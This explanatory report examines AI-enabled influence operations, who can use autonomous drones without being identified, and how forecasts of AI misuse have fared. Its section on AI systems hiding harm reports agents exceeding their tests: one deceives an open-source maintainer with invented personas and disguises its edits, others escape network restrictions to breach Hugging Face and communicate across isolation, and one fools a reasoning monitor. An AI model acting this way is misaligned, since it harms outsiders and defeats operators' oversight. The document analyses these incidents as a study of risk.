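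The false claim in the Talarico video also spread through chatbots, a new route for propaganda. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim when asked about it. In 2024 Nimmo argued that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with distribution, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. That argument now needs a qualification, because chatbots can distribute a false claim and lend it apparent authority. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots' answers by accident. Nobody has published how many voters heard the claim from a chatbot, and the video had a large audience on X before any chatbot repeated it.

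### Does low reach mean low risk?

The low ratings of most exposed operations are evidence against the more alarming predictions. If cheap AI text were enough to sway a public, some of those 30 operations should have gone further than they did. Still, the ratings should not be relied on too heavily, for several reasons.

OpenAI sees only operators who use its models, and it catches the ones who make mistakes. Its reports would miss operators disciplined enough to keep their plans out of ChatGPT. Those operators may also be better at building an audience, so the reports may understate how many people influence operations reach. The operations that journalists and governments expose could overstate it, since popular fakes attract more scrutiny.

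A ban can also come before an operation has grown. The Burke Institute had a website, a list of supposed experts and a group of Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. If OpenAI had found its operators a year later, they could have made more of these.

The scale suits operations that want to go viral, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it has limits for other kinds. Suppose personas spend a year in an online group of 500 party members and change which candidate the members choose. The operation could succeed completely and remain in Category One, because it never left one community on one platform. The scale can also overrate an operation. An official denial can raise a rating even if few people believed the original claim, and OpenAI found that Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

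Some operators need to hide only the sponsor's identity and don't mind if people recognise the material as fake. Operation Overload emailed its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asked them to investigate, apparently because a debunking would still spread the content. Schroeder and colleagues note that exposure can cause as much confusion as successful deception.

### What holds other actors back

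People outside the leading laboratories already have models good enough for influence operations. DCWeekly's operators doubled their output using AI from 2023, and the Zurich team won arguments using models from early 2025. Epoch AI found that models that run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the leading models within a year, which implies that one person with a good computer could have run a comparable operation by the spring of 2026.

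The benefit from a still better model is also small compared with the benefit from a better outlet. The total effect of an operation is roughly

people reached × share who pay attention × change in each person's opinion.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, an unrestricted AI was about 55% more persuasive than an elite debater. Moving from an account with 172 followers to an outlet with nearly 2 million could multiply the number of readers by more than 10,000. The true increase would be smaller because not all followers are readers, but it would have to be thousands of times smaller before using the AI mattered more than changing outlets.

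States such as Russia, China and Iran already have the model, the staff and the money to build front organisations, and Dark Clark shows that such a front can reach national politics. Commercial firms can sell the same service to smaller states, companies and wealthy individuals, who then depend on the firm to keep its records secret. A small group or a lone activist can match states and firms in writing and persuasion, but would find it much harder to place articles in real newspapers for 15 months or to employ unwitting researchers abroad. Their best chance is a single fake that spreads before anyone traces it, as the Talarico video did.

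A forecast for this kind of harm should therefore depend little on the release dates of new models. Better warning signs would be more operations in Category Four or above, the discovery of more firms like GoLaxy, or evidence that chatbots regularly repeat planted stories. If operators moved to private copies of open-weight models, the first sign would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI's reports would cover a shrinking share of operations.

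## Who can use autonomous weapons without being identified?

Victims of a drone strike know it happened, but they may not know who launched the drone, who supplied it, or whether a person or the drone's software chose the target. Investigators can often identify the supplier from wreckage and shipping records. They identify the launcher less reliably, and they have no dependable way to tell from the outside whether a human chose the target.

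Many actors could therefore use an autonomous weapon without anyone proving that it was autonomous, but far fewer could carry out a long series of strikes without being identified.

### From remote control to choosing targets

Drones differ in how much they leave to the person using them.

| Degree of autonomy | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Watches the drone's camera and steers it to the target | Keeps the drone stable |
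| Preset route | Enters a destination before launch | Flies there |
| Guidance in the last stretch | Picks a target on the screen | Follows the target and steers into it, even if the radio link fails |
| Choosing targets | Sets an area and a kind of target, then launches the drone | Searches the area, picks a target and attacks it |

A drone is an autonomous weapon only if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes such weapons as responding to a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

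Autonomous weapons existed long before modern AI. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case that reprints several documents, includes an account of the Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects. AI has widened the range of things a weapon can look for, which also allows new kinds of mistakes. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn points out that a child walking down the street doesn't carry a powerful radar, but that an AI system judging by appearance might mistake the child for a soldier.

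The same drone can often work in several of these ways, depending on its settings. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that an autonomous drone looks like any other and that even its internal parts won't always show what it can do. A computer recovered from a drone may show that it could choose a target itself, but not that it did so in the attack.

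Investigators can rule out autonomy from wreckage more easily than they can confirm it. Some drones trail an optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands, so a fibre at the scene is strong evidence of a human pilot. A drone with no camera or other sensor can't have searched for a target.

Uncertainty about who chose the target can protect a commander. If a drone kills people in a market, the commander can blame a software error for a deliberate attack, or claim that a person approved a strike that nobody reviewed. Without the operator's records, outsiders would struggle to disprove either claim.

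### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the UN-recognised Government of National Accord began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters. It gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target, as an example of the autonomous weapons involved. It wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

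The Panel's report says that remotely controlled aircraft or autonomous weapons made the attacks, without saying which made any particular strike. It describes how the weapons had been programmed, but not whether a pilot was in contact with them at the time. Some news outlets went further and suggested that drones might have hunted people on their own for the first time. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová reprints, also wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result, but the Panel's report uses that phrase for their Pantsir air-defence systems.

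The Panel had little chance of proving that the drones were operating autonomously, because it had no equipment to intercept their radio signals. According to Theatrum Belli, a French military affairs site, the Panel gathered most of its evidence from a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic, and relied mainly on testimony and social media.

Experts read the passage differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the attack used machine learning, but said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the Kargu-2 had attacked people autonomously. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, was more sceptical, noting that the attack also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

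Turkish officials denied the claim. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish defence official, İsmail Demir, as saying that the armed forces' system for giving the final order is unambiguous. But STM had advertised that the drone could use machine learning against vehicles and people. UNIDIR gives little weight to such advertising or denials, since manufacturers exaggerate their AI and users have reasons to deny it.

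The supplier's identity is the best established of the three facts. The Panel held Turkey responsible for transferring the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of a UN arms embargo. The drones supported the Government of National Accord, whose forces had Turkish military advisers, so the side that launched them is also known. Whether a person chose the targets remains unproven.

### Autonomy in Ukraine and Russia

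Drones have since become the main weapon at the front in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says they carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers drones of every kind and doesn't measure how many choose their own targets.

Attack drones are being bought and made in large numbers at low prices. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, three times as many as in 2024. It budgeted just over 102 billion hryvnias, or roughly $550 per drone. Russia's long-range drones cost far more. Ukrainian military intelligence told CNN in August 2025 that one Russian factory was making more than 5,500 a month, and that the price of each had fallen from about $200,000 in 2022 to $70,000.

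Autonomous guidance in the last stretch of flight seems to make small drones much more effective, mainly because jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. At $550 a drone, a hit would cost about $3,700 at a 15% success rate and $730 at 75%, not counting the guidance equipment.

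Bondar's figures did not come from a controlled trial, and their starting point may be too low. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 20–40% of Ukraine's small attack drones reached their targets.

Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, gives another widely reported percentage, the share of Russia's jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys. This figure reflects the quality of Ukraine's defences, not the accuracy of Russian guidance. Zoria also reports President Zelensky's statement that, according to internal Russian documents, Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

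Most of the autonomous systems that soldiers and officials describe still don't choose their own targets. One Ukrainian soldier told Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), that AI can detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see, and steer towards it. A September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, concluded that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but can't yet fully replace the operator. Костенко (2026) says in *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* that Russia uses AI to recognise targets and plan routes, and that Ukraine uses it in automated gun turrets.

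At least one weapon, a Russian drone called the V2U, may be able to search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that it could, and published details of the Nvidia processor inside it. This physical evidence supports the claim that the drone had enough computing power to do so, but doesn't show how Russian troops used it. Ukraine also benefits when foreign governments worry about Western chips in Russian weapons.

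Outside companies supply some of this technology. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls the drone company founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, a key player in Ukraine's use of AI. In July 2025 another company, Auterion, said it would deliver 33,000 AI guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year. Kits help this technology spread because buyers don't need to know how to build a guidance system.

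The war in Ukraine provides more evidence about what drones can do than about how well their users can hide, because both sides usually have little reason to conceal who is attacking. Ukraine's security service secretly prepared its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases for about 18 months, then claimed credit almost immediately.

### Armed groups and cartels

During the battle for Mosul, Iraq, in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State used drones bought from ordinary shops to film its enemies and drop small bombs. The head of US special operations forces later said that 70 drones had been in the air within 24 hours. Other armed groups have since used drones in similar ways.

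| Group | What it has used | Autonomy documented |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2016–17 | Commercial quadcopters that dropped small bombs | None; remote control |
| The Houthis in Yemen | Long-range explosive drones, mostly of Iranian design | Preset routes; possibly one missile that finds its own target |
| JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel | Commercial quadcopters and small attack drones | None; remote control |
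| Mexican cartels, especially Jalisco New Generation | Commercial quadcopters and small attack drones | None; remote control |

The possible exception is the 358, an Iranian anti-aircraft missile found in shipments bound for the Houthis. American officials told The New York Times in 2020 that it flies to an area and circles while looking for aircraft. If so, it is more like the Harpy than like an AI system that recognises people.

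Attacks with remotely controlled drones have multiplied even without autonomy. Mexico's army recorded 260 attacks with explosive-carrying drones between January and mid-August 2023, more than the 233 it recorded in all of 2022. JNIM has used armed drones in Mali and Burkina Faso since 2023.

The lack of documented cases is only moderate evidence that these groups don't have autonomous weapons. A group that put target-choosing software on a few drones might leave no recognisable sign of it. But the main military advantage of autonomy is that it works despite jamming, and villagers, local police and rival gangs seldom have good jammers, so groups that fight them have little reason to replace human pilots, who make fewer mistakes.

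### Horowitz's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a way to predict which groups will adopt a weapon. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it.

The cost of adopting a weapon depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilians buy the same technology, since a civilian market makes it cheaper. Organisations change more easily when they experiment, define their purpose broadly and are young enough to have few entrenched interests. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to fight in a new way, so very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little but changes how a group recruits and operates. Many newer groups adopted it, while older ones such as the Provisional IRA did not.

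Remote-controlled quadcopters are cheap and have a huge civilian market, and a group needs only a handful of pilots to use a few of them. Horowitz's theory predicts that they should spread quickly even to weak groups, and they did. Within seven years of the battle for Mosul, fighters in the Sahel and criminals in Mexico were using them much as fighters in that battle had.

Using drones by the million requires far more, including training schools, repair workshops, a steady supply of parts, and a way to get target information to pilots. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024. None of the armed groups in the table operates at close to that scale, which also fits the theory.

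The Houthis fit Horowitz's theory less well, because long-range drones require money and engineering that a group like theirs would normally lack. Iran supplied designs and parts, which made up for much of the shortage that should have slowed them down. The theory also barely covers urgency. Horowitz would expect the large, old military bureaucracies of Russia and Ukraine to change slowly, but they changed quickly because they were losing soldiers.

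Autonomous targeting could spread as quadcopters did if it arrives as a cheap kit that pilots can use with little retraining. UNIDIR expects the earliest users to be actors who will try highly imperfect weapons and care little about collateral harm, not the cautious rich states that lead in developing them. Such actors would not need to wait for reliable software.

### Why parts leave more traces than software

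Anyone who has guidance software can copy it as freely as an open-weight model. But a drone also needs motors, batteries and explosives, and its users need somewhere to test it and people who can fly and repair it. All of this involves sellers, transport and witnesses.

The Panel's investigation in Libya shows how much evidence a supply line can leave. The Panel counted 89 flights into the country by Turkish military cargo aircraft between 21 May and 31 December 2020. It used satellite images, photographs of wreckage and shipping data to link weapons to their suppliers. It also rejected as "totally unconvincing" a claim from Turkish warships that a freighter they were escorting carried medical supplies.

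Every additional strike gives investigators more to work with. Suppose each recovered drone has a 10% chance of revealing its supplier. One drone will probably reveal nothing, but with 20 the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

The real figure would be lower if all 20 came from the same batch and carried the same clues, but a campaign would still be much harder to deny than a single strike.

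A group that adds autonomy to drones it already owns leaves few new traces, perhaps only a small computer with many innocent uses. Investigators could therefore get better at finding suppliers without getting better at telling whether a person or the software chose the target. The supply of drones and explosives limits who can carry out these attacks, and a new AI model changes that limit less than it changes what an attacker using only software can do.

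### How often do investigators identify the attacker?

In several well-known cases, investigators identified at least the supplier. After missile strikes near Tripoli in April 2019, UN experts recognised the weapon from photographs of debris as a Chinese-made type that nobody had used in Libya before. Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report* describes how this led them to suspect that the United Arab Emirates was involved. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The FBI traced the recovered drone's navigation system to an Iranian company, and US prosecutors charged two men that December.

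Knowing who supplied a weapon doesn't always show who used it, and an ally can help hide the attacker by falsely claiming responsibility. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but UN experts on Yemen doubted the claim, partly because the weapons did not seem to have the range to reach the sites from Houthi territory. The United States and several European governments blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

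In some cases the public never learned who was responsible. Thirteen improvised drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Russia named the area they had come from, but no group claimed the attack. In October 2023, drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 89 people, according to the health ministry. No group claimed that attack at the time either. Syria had many armed groups with similar equipment, and independent investigators could rarely reach the sites.

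These cases suggest that attacks are usually attributed when the victim is a state with good laboratories and intelligence, and that attribution is much less certain elsewhere. The cases are too few and too famous to give a rate. A rate would be easier to calculate here than for espionage, because explosions are recorded even when nobody knows who caused them, whereas undiscovered intrusions are missing from the data. A researcher could take every recorded drone strike in one year and count how many were still unattributed two years later.

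Attribution may also change little. The Panel's findings about Turkey did not lead to UN sanctions against it. The historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argued in 2018 that states often run covert operations whose sponsor is an open secret, because even an unconvincing denial gives other governments an excuse not to retaliate. A state that wants only this much deniability doesn't need to hide its link to the weapons very well.

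### The November 2026 review conference

The main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), members instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and will decide later whether it should be binding.

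A majority of states had wanted a legally binding instrument. The campaign Stop Killer Robots lists 98 supporters, by its own count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

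Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a text proposed at about two in the morning under which states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Løvold calls the outcome a setback, while the conference's Swiss president called it a significant step forward. The experts' previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (UN, 2025). Working on the instrument itself is a small advance on that, but any one member can still block the result. Some observers told Farge that states should consider a separate process outside the convention, which could move faster but might leave out the largest arms producers.

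### Could anyone verify a rule?

A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone's autonomy may depend on software that its owner can replace before an inspection and again afterward. UNIDIR warned after the Libyan case that this could make any rule based on a broad idea of autonomy hard to enforce.

Rules about where and how armed forces use the weapons would be somewhat easier to check. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. It proposed limits on the rest, including on the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the presence of civilians. Satellite images and witnesses could show that a strike had hit a crowded town, but not whether the weapon had chosen its own targets, so an accused state could say that a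 person had been in control.

Records could help test such an answer. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep sealed data on every strike, including the human operator's decision, and register a digital fingerprint of the data. An investigator could ask for the record of a suspicious attack and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would work only for states that agreed to take part and could not avoid recording a strike. Armed groups and cartels would keep no such records, so a treaty would restrain them mainly by leading states to control who receives the weapons and guidance kits.

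## Do AI systems hide harm from the people who run them?

In 2026, AI agents attacked people and companies that nobody had asked them to attack, and the organisations running the agents took days or months to find out. Most of the harm these operators missed was visible in their own records. One agent tried to hide its actions from its target, but nobody has shown that it was also hiding them from its operator.

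### AISI's July 2026 test

In July AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

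In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

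The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour, so the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It has since searched older tests for cases it missed, and had covered about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

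The test itself partly caused this behavior, because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also went beyond the test in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed that the models' training made this unnecessary.

### What the October follow-ups found

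Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. AISI and Anthropic each investigated why and published their findings on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs in 43. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty.

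AISI's researchers replayed the attack in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that with all 16 added, the model continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25.

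If asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually answer that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. An operator who asks a model about its plans may therefore get a correct answer and still mispredict what the model will do.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

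| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
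| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned much more often that someone might be testing their behaviour, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

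XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about what caused the improvement. Anthropic credited changes in training in an earlier assessment of its own incidents and offered some evidence. Both explanations could be partly right.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In Anthropic's own simulation of a similar incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI's figures for those two newer models were 1% or less. Forecasters shouldn't treat either set of figures as the rate in ordinary use.

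### The breach of Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face did much more damage. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. Like AISI, it had turned off some safeguards, but it had meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents got around its internet restrictions on 8 July, went looking for material that would help them solve the test, and identified Hugging Face as a possible source.

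The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. They ran their own commands on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), about 700 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

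Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI, which was running the models behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out real signs of an attack. The company called in law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and disclosed the still unattributed attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.

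OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, 12 days after its agents had reached the internet and nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's production systems. It had missed several chances to find out sooner:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
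- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal server, staff discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got onto the internet.

The alert that finally prompted a full response, on 19 July, was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have had to wait to hear about the attack from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

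### Unobserved harm and concealed harm

An AI system conceals harm only if it does something in order to keep an observer from finding out. Harm that an operator misses because nobody looked, or because nobody understood the evidence, is merely unobserved.

Anthropic's incidents are the clearest examples of unobserved harm. In four cases, Claude models attacked real systems during hacking tests that a partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. One model confused a real company with the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic found three of the cases in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

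| Event | How long the operator didn't know | Did the agents try to hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Up to three days | From the maintainer, yes; from AISI, not shown |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 12 days after the agents reached the internet | From OpenAI, not shown; staff had seen several signs |
| Anthropic's January case | About seven months | No, according to Anthropic |

The January case went unnoticed for longer than the 122-day median that Mandiant reports for espionage, even though the model, unlike spies, did not work hard to stay hidden.

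Of the three cases, only AISI's has good evidence of concealment, but AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with a real person. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, it would have seen its deception as part of that exercise, but the maintainer was still deceived.

Some of Anthropic's findings don't fit either description neatly. Its newer monitors for reckless behaviour read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the case involving Mythos 5. The model's persistent arguments that its surroundings were simulated convinced the monitor. Anthropic and AISI both think this reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task. Such reasoning can mislead an observer even if the model isn't trying to. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer,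 which is a weak sign of something closer to concealment.

An agent that hid its actions well might not appear in any of these reports. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That result is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but the company relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access.

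### Operators with fewer staff and records

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have security teams, detailed records and experts who study how models behave, yet all three were slow to notice. A small company, local authority or criminal group running a capable open-weight model would usually have fewer of these resources. Its agents could harm strangers without anyone at the organisation intending it or knowing about it.

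Many organisations keep network records for only 90 days, so they could not have used them in August to find an incident from January. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach partly because its staff had preserved files in which the agents had stored Hugging Face's credentials. Without such files, an operator might honestly deny responsibility, as OpenAI would presumably have done if anyone had asked on 17 July.

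Small operators also have less reason to prepare. Suppose an agent harms an outsider in one of every 10,000 long tasks, and a firm runs 2,000 such tasks a year. The firm has an 18% chance of at least one incident in a year, so it may go several years without any and conclude that its agents are safe. Ten thousand such firms would together average 2,000 incidents a year. If firms noticed one incident in five, they would miss 1,600 a year. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

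A firm that discovers an incident may keep quiet about it, particularly if it expects a lawsuit. People would then be hiding harm that the AI system had not hidden.

The safeguards on hosted models hinder wrongdoers, and they also give honest customers some protection from their own agents. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A firm that runs a private copy of a model has to supply its own safeguards.

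### Would smaller operators do less damage?

Weaker models and smaller deployments are likely to cause less damage. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's simulations, and the main reason it gave was that it could not find a practical way to. OpenAI's agents also had advantages few firms could match, including hundreds of other agents to work with and a research model trained to persist and collaborate.

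Nearly all the documented cases come from hacking tests. Most firms will use agents for accounting, customer service or programming, and won't tell them to attack anything. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

Ordinary use has still produced at least one troubling case. Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected code from an agent built with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack was public, so the harm was not concealed, but nobody had set the agent a hacking challenge.

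Using a weaker model also gives only temporary protection. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models stopped mainly by practical obstacles would attack more often where attacking was easier, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading models at hacking. Mythos 5.1 scored low, which suggests that a more capable model need not be more dangerous, but that depends on training that other developers may not repeat. The open-weight GLM-5.3 broke instructions in some of Irregular's tests.

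A small deployment can also do serious damage. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, agents worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours. The damage an agent can do depends partly on what its operator lets it access. A single agent with permission to edit a clinic's patient records could ruin them without any hacking skill.

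## How good have forecasts of AI misuse been?

Forecasters have usually been too slow about what AI systems would be able to do. They have been less consistent about who would misuse AI and how much damage would follow. The forecasts below date from 2018 to 2026. Each judgement gets one of four marks:

- borne out
- too slow, if events came sooner or went further than forecast
- too fast, if events came later or fell short
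- open, if the deadline has not passed or nobody can tell.

### The British probability scale

The NCSC has published three assessments of how AI would change cyberattacks. It uses the same probability terms as other British intelligence analysts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
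| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Events the NCSC calls unlikely should still happen about three times in ten, so one of them happening doesn't prove the agency wrong. A few successes don't prove much either. If five independent events each have an 85% chance, all five will happen only 44% of the time.

News reports often lose these distinctions. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" (80–90% on the official scale) that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, says in its first sentence that Britain "will likely face" AI attacks on its infrastructure. "Likely" means 55–75% on the same scale, and the headline's "will" expresses no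 uncertainty.

### The NCSC's three assessments

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covered the following two years. The agency expected AI to help every kind of attacker write deceptive messages, and to help novices most, because they started with little skill. It expected AI to give only minimal help to states and organised criminals in moving through a network after breaking in, and no help to novices.

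In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that AI attack tools would spread to more states and groups, but that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations.

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* followed in November 2026 and covers the period to 2028. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the agency expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques, and not to hand whole attacks to autonomous systems.

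| Published | Judgement | NCSC's term | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the number and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Open |
| January 2024 | Attackers will improve existing methods | None | Borne out |
| January 2024 | Only actors with good training data, expertise and money will make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | Borne out, but only just |
| January 2024 | AI will give minimal help, or none, in moving through networks | None | Too slow |
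| January 2024 | Criminal and commercial markets will spread AI tools | Almost certain | Borne out |
| May 2025 | More states and groups will get AI intrusion tools | Highly likely | Borne out |
| May 2025 | Only highly capable states will use AI to its full potential | None | Too slow |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks will arrive by 2027 | Unlikely | Too slow on ability, open on criminal use |
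| May 2025 | Skilled attackers will use AI automation to help avoid detection | Highly likely | Open |
| November 2026 | States will use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |
| November 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |

The NCSC was right that attackers would keep using familiar methods. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

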